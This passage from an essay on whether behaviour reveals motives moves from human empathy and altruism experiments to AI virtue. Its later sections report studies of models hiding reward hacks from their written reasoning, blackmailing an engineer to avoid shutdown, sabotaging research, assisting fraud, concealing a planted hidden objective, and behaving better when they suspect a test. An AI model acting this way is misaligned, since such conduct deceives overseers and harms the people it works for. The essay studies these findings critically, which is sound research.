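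*Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane, 2020) combined 177 results from 85 papers on how instructions affect the empathy people report. Compared with giving no instructions, asking people to stay objective lowered their reported empathy by almost half a standard deviation. Asking them to imagine the other person's feelings raised it by only 0.08 of a standard deviation, which could easily be chance. So the "high-empathy" readers of Janet's notes probably felt what they would have felt anyway, while the others held their empathy back. At least among the participants, who were mostly students in North America and Western Europe, people seem to feel pity without being asked to.

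Yamamoto and Hashimoto (2026) gave 100 Japanese students ¥500 each to divide with a stranger, and told some of them that the stranger had just lost ¥400 in a lottery. When the stranger would learn how much the student gave, strangers who had lost money received ¥318 on average and the others ¥192. When the stranger would not know there had been money to divide, the averages were ¥210 and ¥229, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Yamamoto and Hashimoto infer that misfortune makes people more generous only when their own reputation is at stake.

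However, the students did not report more empathy for strangers who had lost money. Their average on a seven-point scale was 3.66 for these strangers and 3.77 for the rest. Yamamoto and Hashimoto suspect that the questionnaire missed what the students felt, but perhaps the students felt little pity, since losing ¥400 is not much like being lonely or getting electric shocks. In that case the experiment shows that people care about their reputation, which was not in dispute, but not what they do when they feel sorry for someone.

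### Seeing oneself in the other person

In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), Robert Cialdini, Brown and colleagues proposed a rival explanation, that people help those in whom they see part of themselves. They called this feeling "oneness" and argued that help motivated by it isn't selfless, because it is partly directed at the helper. This explanation doesn't depend on reputation or discomfort.

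In their first study, 90 students each thought about a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a family member, and imagined that this person had just been evicted. The students rated their feelings and said how much they would do to help, with options that included doing nothing, handing over an apartment guide and having the person to stay for a week. To measure oneness, the researchers asked them to choose between seven pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, and to say how far they would use "we" for themselves and the other person. In this study and two more, empathy no longer predicted helping once the researchers allowed for oneness. *The effects of perspective taking on motivations for helping: Still no evidence for altruism* (Maner, Luce and colleagues) later reported a similar result.

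Batson's group found problems with Cialdini's methods, ran two experiments that avoided them, and again found that empathy led to helping. Even if Cialdini was right about the statistics, he would still have to show that people who help someone they feel merged with are acting in their own interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Sophia, who at 30 saves money for herself at 70. This is self-interested because the old woman will be Sophia. A student who picks two nearly coinciding circles to represent himself and his brother doesn't believe that he is his brother, and would be deluded if he did. Cialdini and his colleagues accept this, since they say that people merge their "conceptual" identities and do not mistake one body for another. So a mother who says "we" about herself and her son, and gives him the only bed, is not looking after herself in any ordinary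 sense.

Cialdini and his colleagues also appeal to evolution. Kin share genes, and friendship, similarity and familiarity may be signs of shared genes, so helping people who show these signs can spread the helper's own genes. This may explain why parents came to love their children, but it doesn't show that parents' real aim is to spread their genes.

Their criticism of Batson's overall strategy is stronger. He ruled out egoistic motives one at a time, each in a different situation. But sadness may play a part in one experiment even if it doesn't explain helping in another. A researcher would have to exclude all the egoistic motives in the same experiment.

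Experiments have hardly tested some motives. The perfectly kind believer would have helped Janet even in secret, because he thinks a god is always watching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same possibility about Batson's participants, many of whom may have believed that God knew what they decided and would punish them for refusing to help, especially when the person in need was easy to pity. For this and other reasons, Stich, Doris and their co-authors judge that Batson has made altruism a serious possibility but that his findings "are not conclusive".

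Ruling out every selfish motive would not establish altruism either. Some people may have an ultimate desire to uphold a principle, as Kant's grieving man did, or to follow whatever rules their culture has taught them. Batson says there is no clear evidence either way on whether principles ultimately motivate people. This gap matters less for the motivation objection than for Batson, because Albus's wish to do the generous thing and Minerva's wish to help are both motives that the money-minded surgeon lacks. But someone who gives only because people in his village give has neither motive, and an experiment that ruled out only selfish motives would not distinguish him from Albus and Minerva.

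### Nine out of ten

Batson also found a way to identify people who appear fair but are not. In a 1997 study, he and his colleagues told each of twenty students to assign two tasks, one to herself and one to another participant, who did not exist. One task offered raffle tickets for correct answers, and the other was dull and offered nothing. The researchers mentioned to each student that most people thought a coin toss was the fairest way to decide, gave her a coin and left her alone.

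Of the ten students who tossed the coin, nine gave themselves the better task. If all ten had followed a fair coin, nine or more would have got the better task only about once in 93 times. The students may have told themselves that they had not decided which side meant what, so the researchers labelled the sides in a later experiment. Most of those who tossed the coin still gave themselves the better task. When the researchers sat people in front of a mirror, however, exactly half of those who tossed the coin did so.

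Batson calls the motive behind such results moral hypocrisy, the wish to appear moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifices that being moral requires. The students were alone, so they were at least partly trying to appear moral to themselves. Like Glaucon's perfectly unjust man, some of them seem to have wanted a reputation for justice, but in their own eyes. The mirror probably made it harder for them to toss a coin, ignore the result and still feel fair.

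### Paying people to do good

Paying people can also show how much an audience matters to them. In *Doing Good or Doing Well?*, Ariely, Bracha and Meier (2009) asked people to press two computer keys repeatedly, and gave money to a charity according to how much they pressed. Some participants also earned money for themselves. Some had to tell the others in the room how they had done, while the rest could keep it to themselves.

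In private, people worked a good deal harder when they were paid. In public, they worked hard anyway, and payment made almost no difference. Ariely and his colleagues explain this by what the effort conveyed to the people watching. Working for a charity in front of others makes a person look generous, but if everyone knows that she is earning money too, they can put her effort down to that. So payment gave people one reason to work and weakened another. (People who had an audience may also have been close to their maximum speed, but an experiment with exercise bikes in a gym pointed the same way.)

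Joan's hospital made a similar change when it offered a bonus to nurses whose patients felt well cared for. The bonus may have led nurses to visit more often when nobody else was around. It also gave patients who heard about it a reason to wonder about the motives of nurses who had been kind to them all along.

### Helping without looking

Outside experiments, people can still notice how others help. Suppose a man going into hospital asks two friends to look after his dog. One says yes immediately. The other first asks how long it will be for, whether the dog bites and who will pay for the food, then agrees. The dog would get the same care from either friend, but most people would feel surer of the first. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) uses a mathematical game to explain why.

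At the start of each round, the first player receives a sealed envelope that contains the temptation, which is what she would gain by letting her partner down this time. It is usually small but sometimes large. She can open the envelope or leave it shut, and then she either cooperates or defects. Her partner sees what she did, including whether she looked, and decides whether to stay or to leave for good, which is worth nothing to either of them from then on. If he stays, there is another round with probability *w*. These are the payoffs for a single round, with invented figures:

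| | First player | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | *a* = 1 | *b* = 1 |
| She defects when the temptation is small (probability *p* = 0.8) | *c*ₗ = 2 | *d* = −10 |
| She defects when the temptation is large (probability 1 − *p* = 0.2) | *c*ₕ = 20 | *d* = −10 |

If *w* is 0.9, a relationship in which she always cooperates is worth *a*/(1 − *w*) = 10 to her. Not looking then matters under three conditions:

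1. *c*ₕ > *a*/(1 − *w*). A large temptation is worth more than the whole relationship (20 against 10), so a player who opens the envelope and finds one will take it.
2. *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d* < 0. A partner who stayed with someone loyal only when the temptation is small would lose 1.2 a round on average, so he does better to leave.
3. *a*/(1 − *w*) > *pc*ₗ + (1 − *p*)*c*ₕ. She gains more from lasting cooperation (10) than from defecting once without knowing the temptation, or from looking and taking whatever is there (5.6 on average).

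Under these conditions, one stable arrangement is that she always cooperates without looking and he leaves as soon as she looks, since neither can do better by changing strategy alone. He leaves even if she looks and then cooperates, because her cooperation shows only that the temptation was small this time, and sooner or later there will be a large one.

This gives Bryony's partner a reason to be glad that she jumped in without weighing the alternatives, apart from any credit she deserves. Aristotle trusted sudden alarms for a similar reason. But the model describes which strategies benefit players, and not looking benefits them greatly. Players need not realise this, since Hoffman and his colleagues show that evolution or learning could lead them to the same strategy. A person may refuse to look because she loves her friend, or because she has noticed that people who ask questions are less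 popular.

In *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman, Nowak and Rand (2016) tested both ideas with real money. In one experiment, participants could help someone else at a cost to themselves, and could choose whether to find out the exact cost first. In another, the researchers recorded how long participants spent considering the cost. Other participants then decided how much money to entrust to the potential helpers, without knowing how much they would get back.

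People entrusted more to those who had helped without calculating, and those people did return more. But participants were also more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they reached their decision. So helping without calculating is good evidence that someone is trustworthy, but some people do it partly to show that they are.

### One student at a time

Such experiments can show how much a motive matters in a group. Researchers assign people to situations at random, so the groups are alike on average, and a large enough difference between them must come from the situation. Among students who felt little for Elaine, seven of the eleven who could not easily escape offered to take her shocks, but only two of the eleven who could easily escape did. So roughly five of the seven probably offered because they wanted to spare themselves eight more rounds, and the other two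 would have offered in any case. Because each student was in only one group, the results don't show which two these were, and all seven could sincerely say they would have offered anyway.

Of the ten students who tossed a coin, nine took the better task. A fair coin would have given it to about five, so about four of the nine probably ignored the result. Each of the nine can say that she won. A hidden camera would have identified the cheats, but it wouldn't have shown which of the winners were honest, since some of them would have cheated if they had lost.

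Opposite responses can also cancel out in an average. If payment in public encouraged half of Ariely's participants and discouraged the other half about equally, the total would hardly change, even though payment had affected everyone.

If Joan's hospital withdrew the bonus from half its wards, chosen at random, and nurses on those wards then sat with their patients a third less often than nurses on the others, the manager would know that the bonus had been motivating some of the nurses, but not whether Joan was one of them. To find out, he would have to pay Joan the bonus in some months and not in others, and see whether she visited more often when she was paid it. If she did, he would have good evidence that the bonus motivated her. If she didn't, he would know only that she didn't need the bonus to visit. She might be visiting out of compassion, a sense of duty or fear of God, or because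 she had guessed why her pay kept changing.

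## Can behaviour show that an AI system has the motives and feelings of virtue?

The manager might give up trying to find out what motivates his nurses and buy an AI system to answer the bells at night. It talks to patients through a bedside speaker and wakes a nurse when somebody needs one. At four in the morning a man rings because he is frightened. The system asks him what is wrong, keeps him company for an hour and never sounds impatient. If Joan had done this, a sceptic could have asked whether she did it for the bonus, but it isn't clear that the system has any motive to ask about.

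### Right actions without an inner life

Constantinescu and Crisp (2022), in *Can Robotic AI Systems Be Virtuous and Why Does This Matter?*, discuss robots that keep isolated people company. Following Aristotle, they take virtue to require the right actions, done with the right feelings and in the right way. They argue that AI systems meet none of these requirements, so a robot can behave virtuously but cannot be virtuous.

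Their claim about right actions is the easiest to dispute. On Hirji's reading of Aristotle, even an unjust man can do a just act, and a robot that shares out scarce painkillers fairly would seem to do the same. A machine that feels nothing and chooses nothing can't have the right feelings or make the right choices, but the argument assumes that the machine is like this. Anyone who doubts that about a particular system needs a way to check. *Virtue and artificial moral intelligence* suggests one approach, which treats virtue in machines as developing in stages, as it does in people. It counts perception, imagination and foresight among the abilities that have to develop, so a run of correct acts would not be enough.

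In a 2015 paper on autonomous weapons, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that machines can't act for the right reasons because they can't act for reasons at all. They imagine a racist who longs to kill members of an ethnic group and gets his chance when his country fights a just war against them. He kills only soldiers he is allowed to kill, but he does it for a vile reason. An autonomous weapon has neither good nor vile reasons, because acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, or at least the ability to treat a fact as a reason.

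The answer depends on what beliefs and desires are. If they are sets of dispositions, as Schwitzgebel thinks beliefs are, we would have to examine a machine before denying that it has any. In 2015 such an examination hardly seemed worthwhile, but the need for one is harder to dismiss now that AI systems can work towards a goal for hours and change their plans when something goes wrong.

Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, remark that worries about moral decisions by machines often centre on missing mental capacities such as empathy. For the philosopher Carissa Véliz, the main issue is feeling. In *Moral zombies* (2021), she compares algorithms to the zombies of the philosophy of mind, imaginary creatures that are physically identical to conscious people but experience nothing. She thinks algorithms are a functional version of these zombies, because they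 can do what moral agents do without any experience. Véliz argues that understanding what it means to hurt someone requires knowing from experience what pain is. For an algorithm that feels nothing, "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. She concludes that something that can't feel can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons.

People born unable to feel physical pain can still understand why they mustn't hurt others. Véliz could reply that they know other kinds of suffering. Her broader claim, that valuing requires feeling of some kind, is plausible but hard to test, since every creature that we are sure values things also feels. Her argument also limits what behaviour can show. If a zombie could act exactly like a moral agent, we can't tell from good conduct which of the two we have met, and we need some other reason to think that algorithms don't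 feel.

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same difficulty. His *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (2009) is concerned with how artificial agents appear to us and affect us. He has since argued that robots might learn to create the appearance of having emotions and being fully moral. He thinks this is less troubling than it sounds because human morality relies on appearances too. We accept a friend's sympathy, for example, without asking for proof that it is real.

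He is right that we never observe another person's sympathy directly, but we have more evidence for it than how the person looks. Hilda has a nervous system like her patients', grew up among people who comforted her, and has presumably been frightened in the night herself. When she looks worried, the simplest explanation is that she is in the state that makes the rest of us look worried. This explanation is far less secure for a machine that came to look worried in a different way.

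### Why kind words prove less

Language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, first learn to predict the next word in a large amount of human writing, including novels, letters, sermons and advice columns, where people often comfort one another. A model that does this well can produce what a compassionate person would say, much as a novelist can write a saint's dialogue without being a saint.

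The developers then train the model on approval. People, or programs that imitate their judgments, score its answers, and the training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Joan's hospital did something similar when it paid a bonus for good questionnaires, but Joan already wanted other things before the bonus. Some developers also try directly to give a model both the appearance and the substance of good character. *Claude's Constitution*, in which the AI company Anthropic describes the character it wants its model Claude to have, uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom". Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts because it learned from human text. So if Claude describes its conduct in terms of virtue, that is roughly what one would expect whether or not the description is true.

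Suppose, to use invented figures, that 90 in 100 compassionate nurses would sit with a frightened man for an hour, but only 30 in 100 other nurses would. Learning that a nurse did so should triple the odds that she is compassionate. Now suppose that developers have trained a model until it comforts frightened people 99 times in 100, whether or not anything in it resembles compassion. Learning that it comforted someone should barely change the odds that it has anything like compassion.

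Children also learn moral talk by imitation and approval, but a child has been hurt and frightened long before she can say "that's unkind", and the words attach to feelings she already has. A language model learns the words first, and although it may have acquired motives or feelings along with them, we can't tell from the words alone.

Sacrifice can also be evidence of motive. The offers to take Elaine's place were impressive because electric shocks hurt, and Joan gave up her own time to sit with the dying man. As far as anyone knows, the system gives up nothing by staying on the line for an hour, so its patience involves no sacrifice that a motive would have to explain.

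### Competence and imitation

Researchers who test language models' morals have run into the same problem. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, complain that existing tests mostly check whether a model's judgments match those of humans. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, add that the tests tend to use ready-made scenarios whose moral features are already obvious. Models had beaten ordinary people on such scenarios, but several did worse than ordinary people when the researchers hid the moral features among irrelevant details. The models are now old, but the method is good because it tests whether a model notices those features. The man on the underground train who knew that people should give up their seats would have passed the usual test. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, instead grade the reasoning behind a model's verdict, checking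 whether it identifies and weighs the considerations that matter.

In 2026 Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors, several of them at Google DeepMind, published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them because of morally relevant considerations. This is close to the distinction between doing the right thing and doing it for the reasons that make it right. According to UAB, the university of one of the co-authors, the distinction matters before anyone relies on a model to decide, for instance, how to allocate organs for transplant.

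One obstacle they describe is the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate moral reasoning it has read without reasoning morally itself. Another is that moral decisions depend on many considerations, some of them not moral, and which ones matter changes with the context. They also point out that models serve people around the world who disagree about morality, so there may be no single right answer to judge a model's answers against.

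They recommend two sorts of test, adversarial ones that try to expose imitation and confirmatory ones that look for positive evidence of competence. One of their examples is a man who donates sperm to his son so that the son can have a child. This raises moral questions, such as what it means for a child that his grandfather is also his biological father. It isn't incest, but the question is worded like discussions of incest, so a model that objects on that ground is probably reacting to the wording. If a model doesn't make that objection, and its answers change when relevant facts change but not when irrelevant ones do, it is responding to the right things.

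Such tests can therefore show a good deal about what a model responds to, but its motive is a separate question. Horst's chess player Jenny, for example, cared about good moves only because she wanted to impress Magnus. Similarly, a model might be competent as Haas and colleagues define competence, yet respond to a patient's fear only because training rewarded such responses.

### Written reasoning

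Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model that is about to cheat on a task often writes that it is going to. This reasoning is weaker evidence of a model's motives than it looks, because training can change what a model writes about its shortcuts more easily than it changes the shortcuts.

Google described an example in October 2026, in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. A shortcut, or "reward hack", is a way of scoring well on a task without doing it properly, such as writing code that passes the tests and does nothing else. In one small training run, which was not for a model that Google released, a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

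| Change over the training run | Figure |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions that go with hacking | rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks the model didn't mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If those features are a fair guide, for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, 11 of them silent, it took about 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence. It may not have caused the extra cheating, which can grow in training for other reasons. Penalising a model for admitting a bad motive can stop the admissions without changing the motive. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what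 its models write in their reasoning.

Written reasoning may be getting less informative even without such mistakes. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

### Teaching the reasons

If penalties can teach a model to hide its reasons, perhaps training can also teach it better ones. Anthropic found that its models sometimes behaved badly in invented dilemmas. In one, a model that could send emails and take other actions by itself blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut it down, after discovering that he was having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training such behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, averaging results over three kinds of test: blackmail, sabotaging research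 and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI does the right thing | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

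Training on examples of good behaviour had surprisingly little effect, although the examples closely resembled the tests. Training on advice is the most interesting case, because there a person faces the dilemma and the AI only talks, whereas in the tests the AI faces the dilemma and can act. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour than the models trained on dilemmas like the tests. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution.

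This partly resembles what Aristotle asks of learners, who have to get beyond copying just acts. It is evidence against one explanation of the model's refusals to blackmail people, that it had learned to recognise a certain kind of test and refuse. But it does not show that the model now refuses because blackmail is wrong. The model may instead have learned to write as a certain character, one who gives ethical reasons and acts on them, and to keep that character up in new situations. Kutasov and colleagues suspect something of the sort. Before the new training, the model misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, and we would not credit a man with a settled trait of honesty if he were honest only under his own name.

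They also asked whether a model that had read many documents about its constitution had merely memorised them. Models that remembered the contents better also tended to behave better on the blackmail test, which suggests that they had learned more than the wording. But the models answered "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" differently, and further training on good answers didn't remove the difference.

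Other evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. Lindsey, of its interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud when they worked as agents. These reports are consistent with Kutasov's finding that teaching reasons works better than teaching answers, since that finding doesn't imply that teaching reasons works in every situation. Kutasov and colleagues say that a score of zero on their tests doesn't rule out harmful conduct in situations the tests don't cover.

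A model's failures matter more than its average behaviour in judging its motives. Concern for others that appears in chat but disappears when the model gets access to email is not settled enough to be a virtue.

### Looking inside

So far the machine is a worse subject than Joan, but in one respect it is a much better one. We could not switch off a motive in Edwin or Oscar, the shopkeepers with matching reserve motives. Researchers can do something like this to a language model, which puts them in the position of the electrician with the two lamps. They can copy the model, run the same scene a thousand times, record the activity inside it and alter that activity as it works.

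In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators can find a motive that a model conceals. They trained a version of Claude on documents describing supposed flaws in the programs that score answers during training, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit many of these flaws and to avoid admitting this when asked. The model also exploited other flaws that it had only read about, so it seemed to have acquired a general aim of getting high scores from these programs, whatever they rewarded. Four teams who didn't know about the aim then investigated the model. The three that could examine its internals and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

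This is about as close as anyone has come to detecting a motive like Joan's interest in the bonus. It is limited as evidence about ordinary models because the researchers had planted the aim and could check guesses against it, which nobody can do with an ordinary model. The successful teams also had help from the training data, in addition to the model's internals.

Evidence from inside a model can also help show whether a test has worked. Gyges' ring can't test a man's motives if he suspects a trick, and a model may likewise treat an invented dilemma as a test. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When the researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more. Part of its good conduct, like Joan's on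 the ward, had apparently depended on thinking that somebody was checking.

### A state that works like fear

Anthropic's researchers have looked for emotions in the same way. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They extracted a pattern for each emotion from the model's internal activity, then looked for these patterns elsewhere. When a user mentioned having taken a painkiller, the pattern for fear grew stronger as the dose went from safe to dangerous. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made an early version of the model more likely to commit blackmail in a test, while strengthening the one for calm made it less likely. Strengthening the desperation pattern also made the model cheat more on programming tasks, sometimes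 while its written reasoning stayed composed, much as Putnam's super-Spartans stay composed in agony.

These patterns function in some ways like emotions. The pattern for fear responds to things that are worth fearing, and changing such patterns changes what the model does. If the night system had one, it might become stronger when the man mentioned a pain in his chest and lead the system to wake a nurse sooner. Hilda's worry has the same effect on her, and the system's pattern might work just as well for noticing trouble and acting on it.

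Even if an AI system has a state that works like an emotion, it doesn't follow that the system feels anything. A state works like an emotion if it has the right causes and effects, but it is felt only if there is something it is like to be in it. In human beings the two normally come together, so we seldom need to separate them. Experiments that strengthen or weaken a pattern inside a model measure causes and effects, so they can show that a state works like an emotion but leave open whether it is felt. A functionalist, who thinks that a mental state is nothing more than its causes and effects, would say that a close enough match in these settles both questions. But the match found so far is rough. The patterns mostly follow whatever emotion matters to the next stretch of text, and the same pattern for fear is active when the model writes about a frightened character. Its presence therefore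 doesn't show whose fear it is, if it is anybody's.

Asking the model whether it has feelings doesn't help much. It can describe feelings because it has learned from millions of people describing theirs, and developers can train it to claim them, deny them or say it isn't sure. Researchers could check whether its reports change when they alter the pattern inside it. If the reports change, they are at least about something in the machine. But they would still only describe a state with certain causes and effects, and the man in the bed, who had been talking to the model for an hour, might have wanted to know whether it felt sorry for him.
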